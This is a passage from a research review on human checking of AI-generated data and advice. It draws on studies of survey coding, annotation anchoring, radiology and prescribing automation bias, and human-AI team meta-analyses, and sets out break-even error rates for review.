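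The students who checked by eye left about 31 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who had not checked at all. Because of the remaining errors, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye ended up with a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which indicates how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing and normally lies between 0 and 1. Some of these values were off by more than 0.40.

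A person who types the sheet a second time has to read each answer in the source to enter it, whereas a person who compares by eye already has an answer in front of her and only needs to feel that it matches. Comparing the two typed versions then shows her the few entries that need attention.

This experiment supports re-extraction over review for catching copying errors, but it is less informative about errors of understanding. A student who types 3 instead of 4 is unlikely to make the same slip twice, but a person who misunderstands an accounting rule will probably break it both times, so the two versions will match. The students were also checking their own typing, which may be harder than checking someone else's because people tend to see what they meant to write.

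### Checking another coder's work

For decades, survey organizations have studied how people review other people's work. One coder assigns an answer such as "I fix lorries" to a numbered category, and a second coder often checks that choice. Survey researchers call this *dependent verification* when the second coder can see the first coder's choice. In *independent verification*, the second coder categorizes the answer without seeing that choice, and a rule such as a majority vote settles any disagreement. Reviewing an AI's suggestions is dependent verification with a model as the first coder.

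Many of the first coder's errors remain after checking. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) gives the agency's rule of thumb that half of all wrong codes remain unchanged. In the later experiments summarized in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012), checkers missed at least half of the coding errors. They did better at finding omissions. People who checked a list of an area's housing units added 81% of the missing units.

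The most detailed figures come from death certificates. In the 1970s, coders at the US National Center for Health Statistics converted the medical conditions on each certificate into numeric codes. In *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, Harris and French (1980) had a second coder check 8,973 certificates with the first coder's codes in view. An expert coded the same certificates without seeing anyone else's work, to provide a gold standard.

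The first coders made 1,180 errors, an error rate of 4.27%. The second coders caught 811 of them (69%) and missed 369. They also flagged 357 correct codes, about 1.3% of all codes. At these rates, the break-even point is an error rate of about 1.9%, well below the actual 4.27%, so review helped here. If the second coders had corrected every error they caught and wrongly changed every correct code they flagged, the error rate would have fallen to about 2.6%.

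The false alarms also hid the misses, because the second coders flagged 1,168 codes in total, almost exactly the number that were wrong. They estimated the first coders' error rate at 4.24%, and an agency that looked only at that estimate would have concluded that its checkers had found nearly every error.

The checkers in this study knew they were in a special project and that others would examine their work. Conditions in routine checking had been worse. In 1973 the agency paid cash awards for high output, and a checker had to retype a record only if she changed something. The measured coding error rate was 2.5% under dependent verification that year and 3.2% under independent verification the next year, with almost the same staff and instructions. In the older studies that Harris and French cite, checkers missed between 30% and 70% of errors, depending on how difficult the coding was,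 but rarely flagged a correct code.

Harris and French also compared experts who could see earlier codes with experts who could not. Six of the agency's best coders took turns in both roles. They put the first coder's error rate at 3.60% when they saw the codes from that coder and one other, and at 4.27% when they saw neither. The figures are adjusted for the experts' own mistakes, so the gap is approximate, but seeing the earlier codes apparently made the experts miss about a sixth of the errors.

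These first coders were all human, so much of what looks like misplaced trust in AI may come simply from seeing an existing answer. Harris and French reason that checkers lean towards the first answer when they are unsure, and that changing it takes more work than leaving it alone. Both reasons apply to any first answer, whether it came from a person or a machine.

Lyberg concludes that the better coders should code first and the weaker coders should check their work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Suppose one group makes errors on 10% of records and another on 20%, and checkers from either group find half of the errors. Then 10% of the records end up wrong if the weaker group codes first, but only 5% if the better group does. Lyberg reports that managers resisted this idea.

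By the same reasoning, a model that labels better than the available people should label the records first, and the people should check its labels. But Lyberg's example leaves out false alarms. If the weaker coders wrongly change more than about 5.6% of the correct records, they add more errors than they remove.

### Experts checking an AI's ratings

Experts also raise false alarms. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on each of ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated twelve videos themselves. For each quality, they then saw the AI's score and reasons, rated their agreement on another five-point scale, and could revise their own score.

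The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong and asked them to check it, but didn't tell them that errors had been planted. The right answer is less certain for a rating than for an emissions figure, so the researchers kept only the planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video. This left 26 errors, which they compared with 80 AI scores that were within one point of a reference score.

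If a rating of 1 or 2 for agreement counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They caught larger errors more often, with a catch rate of 29% when the planted score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

At these rates, review breaks even when about 18.5% of the scores are wrong, or 0.10 / (0.44 + 0.10). In the test, 25% were wrong, and changing every flagged score would have lowered that to about 21%. Of the 86 AI scores that the researchers had left unaltered, only six (7%) were more than one point from the reference. If the experts flagged those scores at the same rates, and every false alarm replaced a good score with a bad one, their review would raise the error rate to about 13%.

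That is a warning about what could happen, because the experts only recorded how far they agreed with the AI's scores and didn't correct them. They also seldom revised their own scores, changing 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. An expert may disagree with a score without being willing to overrule it, so people could change far fewer records than they flag.

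The experts had also rated every video before they saw the AI's scores, so they had an independent judgment to compare with those scores. Reviewers normally don't have one, and someone who saw the AI's scores first might catch fewer errors.

Dong and colleagues report that the experts' own ratings improved once they had seen the AI's scores. On the scores without planted errors, their average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Some improvement is plausible, because the AI flagged things the experts had missed. In one biology video, it caught the narrator placing DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, which all twelve experts had missed. But no group rated the videos a second time without the AI, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the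 experts' first ratings as the reference, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

The experts also agreed more with each other after seeing the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the AI helped, since agreement between experts can be measured without the reference. But seeing the same scores can make experts agree more without making them more accurate.

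The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than a model's own errors, because the researchers made them checkable and off by at least two points. There is some evidence that training a model on human approval can make its mistakes harder for people to spot, because people can approve a wrong answer if it is convincing.

### Why people miss rare errors

In both experiments with AI suggestions, wrong ones were common, making up 57% of those Beck and colleagues scored and 25% of those Dong and colleagues compared. Errors are much rarer in a dataset from a good model, and reviewers may miss a larger share of them, as people did with rare targets in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiment. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

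*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that later experiments found the effect with X-rayed luggage, medical images and road hazards. Professional experience doesn't remove it. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that specialists missed many more cancers in everyday breast screening than when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the effect, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and the only one that raised detection also raised false alarms.

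The cause matters for data review. One explanation is the higher decision threshold that Caruso and colleagues found. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same pattern and reports that people also decide more quickly that nothing is there.

Other evidence suggests that people look less when targets are rare. The same review reports that searchers' eyes rest on fewer objects as targets become rarer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays and examined how often the searchers' attention drifted. They attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

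These two explanations have different consequences for a reviewer who changes the records she flags. The earlier reviewer, with a 60% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, had a break-even point of 7.7%. If she raises her threshold as errors become rarer, her break-even point falls. If she instead stops paying attention and accepts half of the records unread, both rates halve, to 30% and 2.5%, and her break-even point stays at 7.7%. If only 4% of the records are wrong, she still does more harm than good, though the net harm is half what it would be if she read every record.

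The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when lesions were rare, and suggests that the task may have been too easy to show a difference. By analogy, a reviewer might still catch impossible dates and garbled numbers when such errors are rare, but miss more of the errors that take effort to find.

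A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who has learned to watch for values from the wrong year may likewise overlook the one table in a thousand where the model has swapped tonnes and thousands of tonnes, an error that could distort an average more than all the others combined.

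Neither experiment with AI suggestions directly tested what happens as a model improves. Beck and colleagues came closest by varying the first three tables, so that some participants saw seven wrong suggestions out of ten and others saw four. The two groups performed alike on the remaining tables. But even four in ten is far more than most researchers would accept from a model, and ten tables leave little time for attention to drift. Their catch rates and false-alarm rates, like those of Dong and colleagues, are therefore probably too high for a dataset in which 4% of records are wrong, and the 18.5% break-even point may not apply to such a dataset.

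## Experiments on labels that call for interpretation

Many labels are less clear-cut than a number in an emissions table, which is either right or wrong. Suppose a researcher sorts interview quotes by what influenced people's decisions about a COVID-19 vaccine, and one speaker recalls her doctor showing her the trial results. One careful reader might label the quote "health care providers", another "basing decisions on data", and a third both. If the model suggests both labels and the reviewer accepts them, it's impossible to say for certain whether the reviewer has missed an error. Without known errors, nobody can calculate a catch rate or a false-alarm rate.

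In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), the strongest predictor of whether a model's labels matched those of human annotators was how much the annotators disagreed among themselves. A reviewer is therefore most likely to see a suggestion she wouldn't have chosen on the texts where the right answer is least certain. These are also the texts where a majority vote, the usual gold standard for such labels, matters most and is least reliable.

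Researchers can still measure how a model's suggestions affect labeling by having some people label texts with the suggestions in view and others label the same texts without them. They then compare how often each group uses each label, how many of the model's labels each group chooses, and how often people within a group agree. A difference between the groups is evidence that the suggestions changed the labels, but it doesn't show whether they improved them.

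### Labelling themes in conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara made this comparison with recorded community conversations in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Their main material was 200 quotes from discussions in New York City about the pandemic and vaccines. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, and annotators recruited through Prolific ticked every theme that applied to a quote. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

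The control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, each in a different form. One saw them in a line of text under the quote, with the heading "Suggested tags". Another saw the same line with a heading that named AI as the source, and the third saw the suggested options already highlighted on the form. A fifth group saw text suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1. The researchers repeated the control and the plain text version with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston and a different list of 41 themes to see whether the results held elsewhere.

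(The preprint counts 410 annotators, while the version that Schroeder and colleagues published in July 2025 counts 350. Seven groups that each label 200 quotes five times, at 20 quotes per person, need exactly 350 people. The preprint mentions that some tasks were reassigned, which may explain part of the difference.)

The table gives the share of GPT-4's themes for the New York quotes that the annotators also chose:

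| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators who saw Llama's suggestions adopted fewer of them, 65% by majority vote. The measure doesn't count any themes that people added themselves.

Majority voting makes the change in individual behaviour look larger than it was. If all of GPT-4's themes were equally easy to accept, each annotator would only have to go from choosing 45% of them to 70%, still a large change, for the majority's figure to rise from about 40% to 84%.

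Suggestions didn't save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected them to. Annotators of the New York quotes averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Some of the extra time may have gone to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which the control group didn't have.

Annotators with suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but they did no better on the questions included to check understanding. Overall, annotators failed those questions 11.6% of the time. The questions were easy, because the researchers had chosen ones on which at least 13 of 15 people had already agreed. The researchers could use them to detect inattention, but not to tell whether suggestions helped or harmed people's understanding of the difficult quotes.

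### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Researchers often use human labels to test how well a model labels. A common score is *F1*, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels that match the gold standard, and *recall* is the share of the gold standard's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect match and low if either precision or recall is low. Suppose GPT-4 assigns a theme to 30 quotes, and a majority of people working without suggestions assigns it to 20, including 12 of GPT-4's 30. Precision is 12/30, recall is 12/20, and F1 is 0.48. Now suppose people see GPT-4's labels first, and the majority accepts 23 of the 30 and adds 5 quotes that GPT-4 left out. Precision rises to 23/30, recall to 23/28, and F1 to 0.79, although GPT-4's labels have not changed.

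Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels people gave without suggestions and 0.79 against labels people gave after seeing its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. This inflation varied widely between themes. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for trust in community organizations but stayed at 0.81 for the post-pandemic future, because people and the model had largely agreed from the start.

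Researchers could easily test a model on its own answers by accident. For example, one team might release a reviewed dataset, and another might later use it as a benchmark without knowing which model suggested the labels.

The labels could also lead to different conclusions about the speakers. "Basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the control group's labels and 19 times in the labels from the group that saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text. That motive went from the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions to a tie for second. A public health agency might plan a different campaign, and the shift would carry over to any estimate calculated from the labels.

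Linguists had demonstrated the circularity with an even clearer comparison. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, worked with parsers, which are programs that identify the grammatical structure of a sentence. They took 360 sentences and made three sets of labels for them. For one set, a trained student labelled each sentence from scratch and another student reviewed the result. For each of the other two, a student reviewed the output of one of two parsers, called Turbo and RBG. The researchers then scored both parsers against all three sets:

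| Labels used as the gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's labels, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's labels, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against the human-made labels, but each scored higher than the other when the gold standard was a corrected version of its own output. This happened even though the students had two months of training and several months of practice. They also had to delete a mark beside each word to approve its labels, a step meant to keep them from overlooking any words.

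### Experts and their topic lists

AI suggestions may influence specialists too, not only paid online workers. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyse long interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first listed the topics in four interviews. Two worked without suggestions and found 14 and 21 topics, which came to 27 different topics when combined. The other two started with 22 topics from GPT-4, identified 14 and 12, and settled on a joint list of 12. They mostly merged or removed GPT-4's topics and rarely added new ones.

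All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed completely. One of these was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on including even though it made up only about 6% of the material. If everyone had started from GPT-4's list, this topic might never have come up.

In a second stage, each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with GPT-4's labels in view and one without. Agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without its labels and 0.72 with them. GPT-4's F1, calculated from average precision and recall, rose from about 0.50 to 0.75, close to the change among Schroeder's online workers. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the labels, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Four people are too few for precise estimates, but all four agreed with GPT-4 more when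 they could see its labels.

In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with six analysts of school improvement plans. The model's suggestions raised the analysts' agreement with the model from 55% to 73%, and their agreement with each other from a kappa of 0.57 to 0.71. But the analysts did not use any of the 13 topics significantly more or less often. The study was small enough that it could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points for several common topics. Many individual labels can also change while the totals stay the same, if reviewers add a topic to some paragraphs and drop it from others. In that case, a researcher who needs only the totals would have less to worry about than one who needs each label to be right.

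### Whether reviewers converge because the suggestions are good

Reviewers might adopt a model's labels because the labels are good. Someone working with 20 themes will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind her of them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts by what they reveal about the speaker, annotators working through a large batch missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, but a model caught it. Majority voting makes such oversights worse, because a theme is dropped if three of five people overlook it. So 19 mentions of data-based decisions could be closer to the truth than 4.

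Choi and colleagues argue that GPT-4's accuracy can't explain why the experts agreed with it, because they agreed much less when they couldn't see its labels. Since only the suggestions changed, Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts were anchored. The comparison supports the claim that the suggestions caused the increase in agreement. But agreement would also increase if seeing GPT-4's labels helped the experts recognize good ones they had overlooked.

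Studies of grammatical labelling can help here, because detailed guidelines give them something closer to a gold standard. In 1993, the Penn Treebank team, which built a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, found that labelling from scratch took twice as long as correcting a program's labels and produced about 50% more errors, according to *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010).

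Fort and Sagot then tested programs of different quality. They had two annotators label the parts of speech in 50 sentences by hand, and later label the same sentences by correcting a program's output. With a program that was 96% accurate, the weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1%, and the stronger annotator's stayed at about 98%. With a program that was only 82% accurate, the weaker annotator still improved slightly, from 94.6% to 95.2%, so this annotator can't simply have copied the program's labels. The stronger annotator dropped from 98.1% to 95.8%, which meant about a dozen more mislabelled words. Fort and Sagot attributed the drop to lapses in concentration, because the errors were obvious. Even with the better program, some of the stronger annotator's errors matched ones the program tended to make, such as labelling past participles as adjectives.

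Suggestions did no harm in a later experiment on Czech sentence structure. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that four annotators were 95.0% accurate when they corrected a parser's output and 94.5% accurate when they worked from scratch, which took about 1.7 times as long. The gold standard was fairly well protected from the parser's influence, because the researchers compared four versions of each text, two of them made from scratch, and had the people who wrote the guidelines settle any differences. A parser error would have escaped notice only if both annotators who worked from scratch had made it too.

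Berzak and colleagues tested quality more directly by having a fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, compare the labels in the three sets without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the human-made labels to the reviewed parser labels 57% to 64% of the time. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one of the parsers proposed, the judges preferred the human-made alternative 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the label, they preferred the alternative only 52% to 58% of the time. So the reviewers had accepted many of the individual parsers' mistakes, but labels that both parsers proposed were nearly as good as the human-made ones. The comparison somewhat favours the human-made labels, because two people had worked on them and only one had worked on each parser's labels.

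Models have improved greatly since the versions of GPT-4 that Schroeder and Choi used, so a reviewer who accepts every suggestion today is probably copying better labels. The size of the improvement may depend on the label. For *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues had three trained people and five models independently label teachers' messages to an AI system, using 72 categories. An education expert then compared pairs of labellings without knowing who or what had produced them. In human–model pairs where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the human's labelling 51.5% of the time.

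Despite that near tie, the results differed widely by category. In disputes over whether a message concerned inquiry and deep questions, the expert endorsed the category 65% of the time when a model had applied it and 23% of the time when a person had. For tiered scaffolding, which means adapting support to students at different levels, the figures were 27% for models and 86% for people. In this one expert's judgment, accepting the models' suggestions would therefore have improved the labels in some categories and made them worse in others.

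### Telling learning from deference

A reviewer may learn from a suggestion, for example by noticing a phrase she had overlooked or realizing that she had read a category too narrowly. Or she may defer to it, accepting it just because the model suggested it. Either would raise her agreement with the model and with other reviewers, and could make her more confident.

One way to separate them is to show reviewers different suggestions for the same text. Reviewers who judge each suggestion on its merits should produce similar labels whichever model's suggestions they see, but the labels from Berzak's students favoured the parser they had been shown. Schroeder and colleagues' data would allow a similar test, because some annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions and others saw Llama's for the same quotes. If GPT-4 scored much lower against the Llama-assisted labels than against the GPT-4-assisted ones,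 deference would be the more likely explanation.

Even when several labels are reasonable for a quote, researchers could also seed the suggestions with clearly wrong ones, such as "social and news media" for a quote about a food bank. The share of these errors that reviewers accept would indicate how often they defer without thinking, at least to implausible suggestions.

A third option is to record people's labels before they see the model's, as the *WhoSaidIt* project does. Experts could then compare each changed label with the original, without knowing which came first. Liu and colleagues also let their expert answer that both labellings were adequate or that neither was, which suits cases where more than one answer is defensible.

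Finally, learning should carry over to new texts labelled without suggestions. Choi and colleagues' study offers slight evidence that it didn't. All four experts had already worked with GPT-4's suggestions when they labelled an interview without them, yet their agreement with GPT-4 on that interview was only 0.44. But four experts is a small sample, and Choi and colleagues didn't measure the experts' agreement with GPT-4 before they had seen any suggestions.

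Some researchers collect several people's readings of a text to learn how readings differ, for instance when people from different backgrounds disagree about whether a post is hateful. If all the annotators see the same AI suggestion first, some of those differences may disappear, even if the annotators learn from every suggestion and every label they accept is defensible.

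## Experiments with expert reviewers

Choi and colleagues tested only four experts, on labels with no clear right answer. Medical experiments offer stronger evidence on whether expertise protects a reviewer because they involve more experts, use cases with fairly well-established answers, and control which suggestions people see.

A radiologist who rates a scan after seeing an AI's rating is doing much the same thing as a researcher who checks an AI-generated record. But a researcher can often settle a question by opening the source, whereas even experts may disagree about a scan. Reading scans is therefore closer to labelling interviews than to checking emissions figures. Doctors also have good reason to raise more false alarms than would be acceptable in a dataset, because missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up.

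### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

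The last column of this table applies the formula for imperfect repairs to the radiologists' results:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Break-even base error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones and overturned slightly fewer right ones. But they still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

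The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the roughly 80% in the first column is their accuracy when the suggestion was correct, not their unaided accuracy. The drop to 20% among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones.

All three groups also overturned nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions (first column). If 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, review by the very experienced group would lower the error rate only to 29%, and review by the inexperienced group would raise it to 38%. These figures may be too pessimistic for other kinds of data, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart and some of the overturned suggestions were probably debatable.

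Dratsch and colleagues made up the AI suggestions and presented them as the output of a new product, and no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez also points out that real AI systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Given the prevalence effect, radiologists might miss an even larger share of such rare errors.

A real AI system can still help experts overall. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also covers, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading.

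A smaller experiment also found that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless features. For the scans with harmless features marked, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The experiment had too few readers to show that long experience protects completely, and Dratsch's results suggest that it doesn't.

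An AI can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The same could happen in a research group that uses a second model to flag doubtful records, because reviewers might look less carefully at the records it doesn't flag.

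Some experts judge the evidence correctly and follow the AI anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees saw wrong risk estimates for breast images. Even when they chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed their patient recommendation to match the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. This fits Skitka's second explanation for commission errors, that people see contrary evidence but discount it.

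The source of the advice may not matter much. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

### Prescribing with correct, wrong and missing alerts

Prescribers, unlike radiologists, can often look up the right answer. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students nine fictional patients, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. The students were in the last two years of their degree, so they had training in safe prescribing but were not yet practising doctors.

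Every student worked through three patients without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with wrong ones. The correct alerts warned about the dangerous medicine, while the wrong ones missed it and warned about a safe medicine instead. The students could consult a standard drug reference throughout and were told to trust it over the alerts if the two disagreed. They also knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

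| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. But when the alert system failed to flag a danger, students missed it far more often than they did without the system. They apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that the medicine was safe.

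If both kinds of mistake count equally, the alerts would do more good than harm as long as they were wrong for fewer than about a third of patients. A real alert system could easily meet that standard. But the students' mistakes would then be concentrated among the patients for whom the system failed, the same pattern Skitka found in the flight simulator.

This experiment is closer to checking extracted data than the mammogram studies are, because the students could look up the right answer. They didn't use the evidence reliably, even though it was easy to access and they had been explicitly warned. Lyell and colleagues also made some cases harder by interrupting the students or giving them longer lists of medicines, but neither change had a significant effect on how often the alerts misled them.

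### Physicians who receive language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the original recommendations, while the other half received versions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

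Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given the original advice averaged 84.9% and those given the altered advice averaged 73.3%; after adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

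Only half of the cases in the second group contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that had them. The physicians could also ignore the advice, and only about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A person reviewing AI-generated records sees every suggestion, so she may be more exposed to errors.

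Physicians in the trial were still susceptible after 20 hours of training. The course may have helped somewhat, since untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second trial, in which 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average judgment of three other models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

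The extra information clearly helped, but it may not have made the physicians check more carefully. A red light on a bad recommendation suggests rejecting it, so they may have just followed the three other models. If so, the benefit would disappear when all the models make the same error.

Sánchez suggests that AI advice helps more when it is easy to check. A radiologist can quickly look again at a spot that the AI has marked, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, reviewers should do better when checking a number against a highlighted cell than when judging whether a simulated patient is medically plausible.

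### When people improve on the AI's answers

These experiments concentrate on wrong suggestions, so they provide little evidence on whether people and AI do better together over a normal mix of cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in data review.

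Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as *Hedges' g*, the gap between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

For a researcher who already has a model's answers, the most useful comparison is between the reviewed answers and the AI's own. The result depends heavily on who was better to begin with:

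| People with AI, compared with | All results | AI better alone | People better alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |

The overall figure of +0.30 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, people working with AI outperformed the AI alone in 165 of 315 results (52%).

In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly, and 69% with the AI's help. They identified 81% of the birds alone and 90% with the AI. Human judgment therefore raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31% on the reviews but cut it to 10% on the birds, where people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

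Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This would explain why a professional qualification made no difference in itself, with experts and non-experts both averaging −0.23 compared with the better of person and AI. An expert is likely to improve a dataset if she outperforms the model on that task, which a researcher can test by having her label a sample without suggestions. A radiologist's or coder's general experience is a weaker guide, and the result may change with the next model.

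The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. About nine in ten results came from tasks where people chose between options or gave a number. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was +0.19 compared with the better of the two. That estimate is too uncertain to establish a benefit, but it is significantly higher than the average for decisions. Writing new test questions with a model's help may therefore work better than checking its labels.

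Later reviews have found much the same. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the 2024 analysis, covers 1,955 results and found that people with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. Only 171 of those results also measured the AI alone. In these, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall is larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. The remaining results, more than 90% of the total, can't show whether the person added anything to the AI's answers.

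The medical evidence has the same gap. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025) pools 15 studies with 498 physicians and finds that those with a language model did slightly better than those without one (*g* = 0.20). This result does not show how physicians with a model compare with the model alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 clinical studies and finds that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two rarely combine their strengths fully. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that clinicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

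*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading of the 2024 analysis, arguing that the experiments paid too little attention to human learning, so people had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. That may be true, but most data reviewers get no feedback either.

### Experts who give good suggestions too little weight

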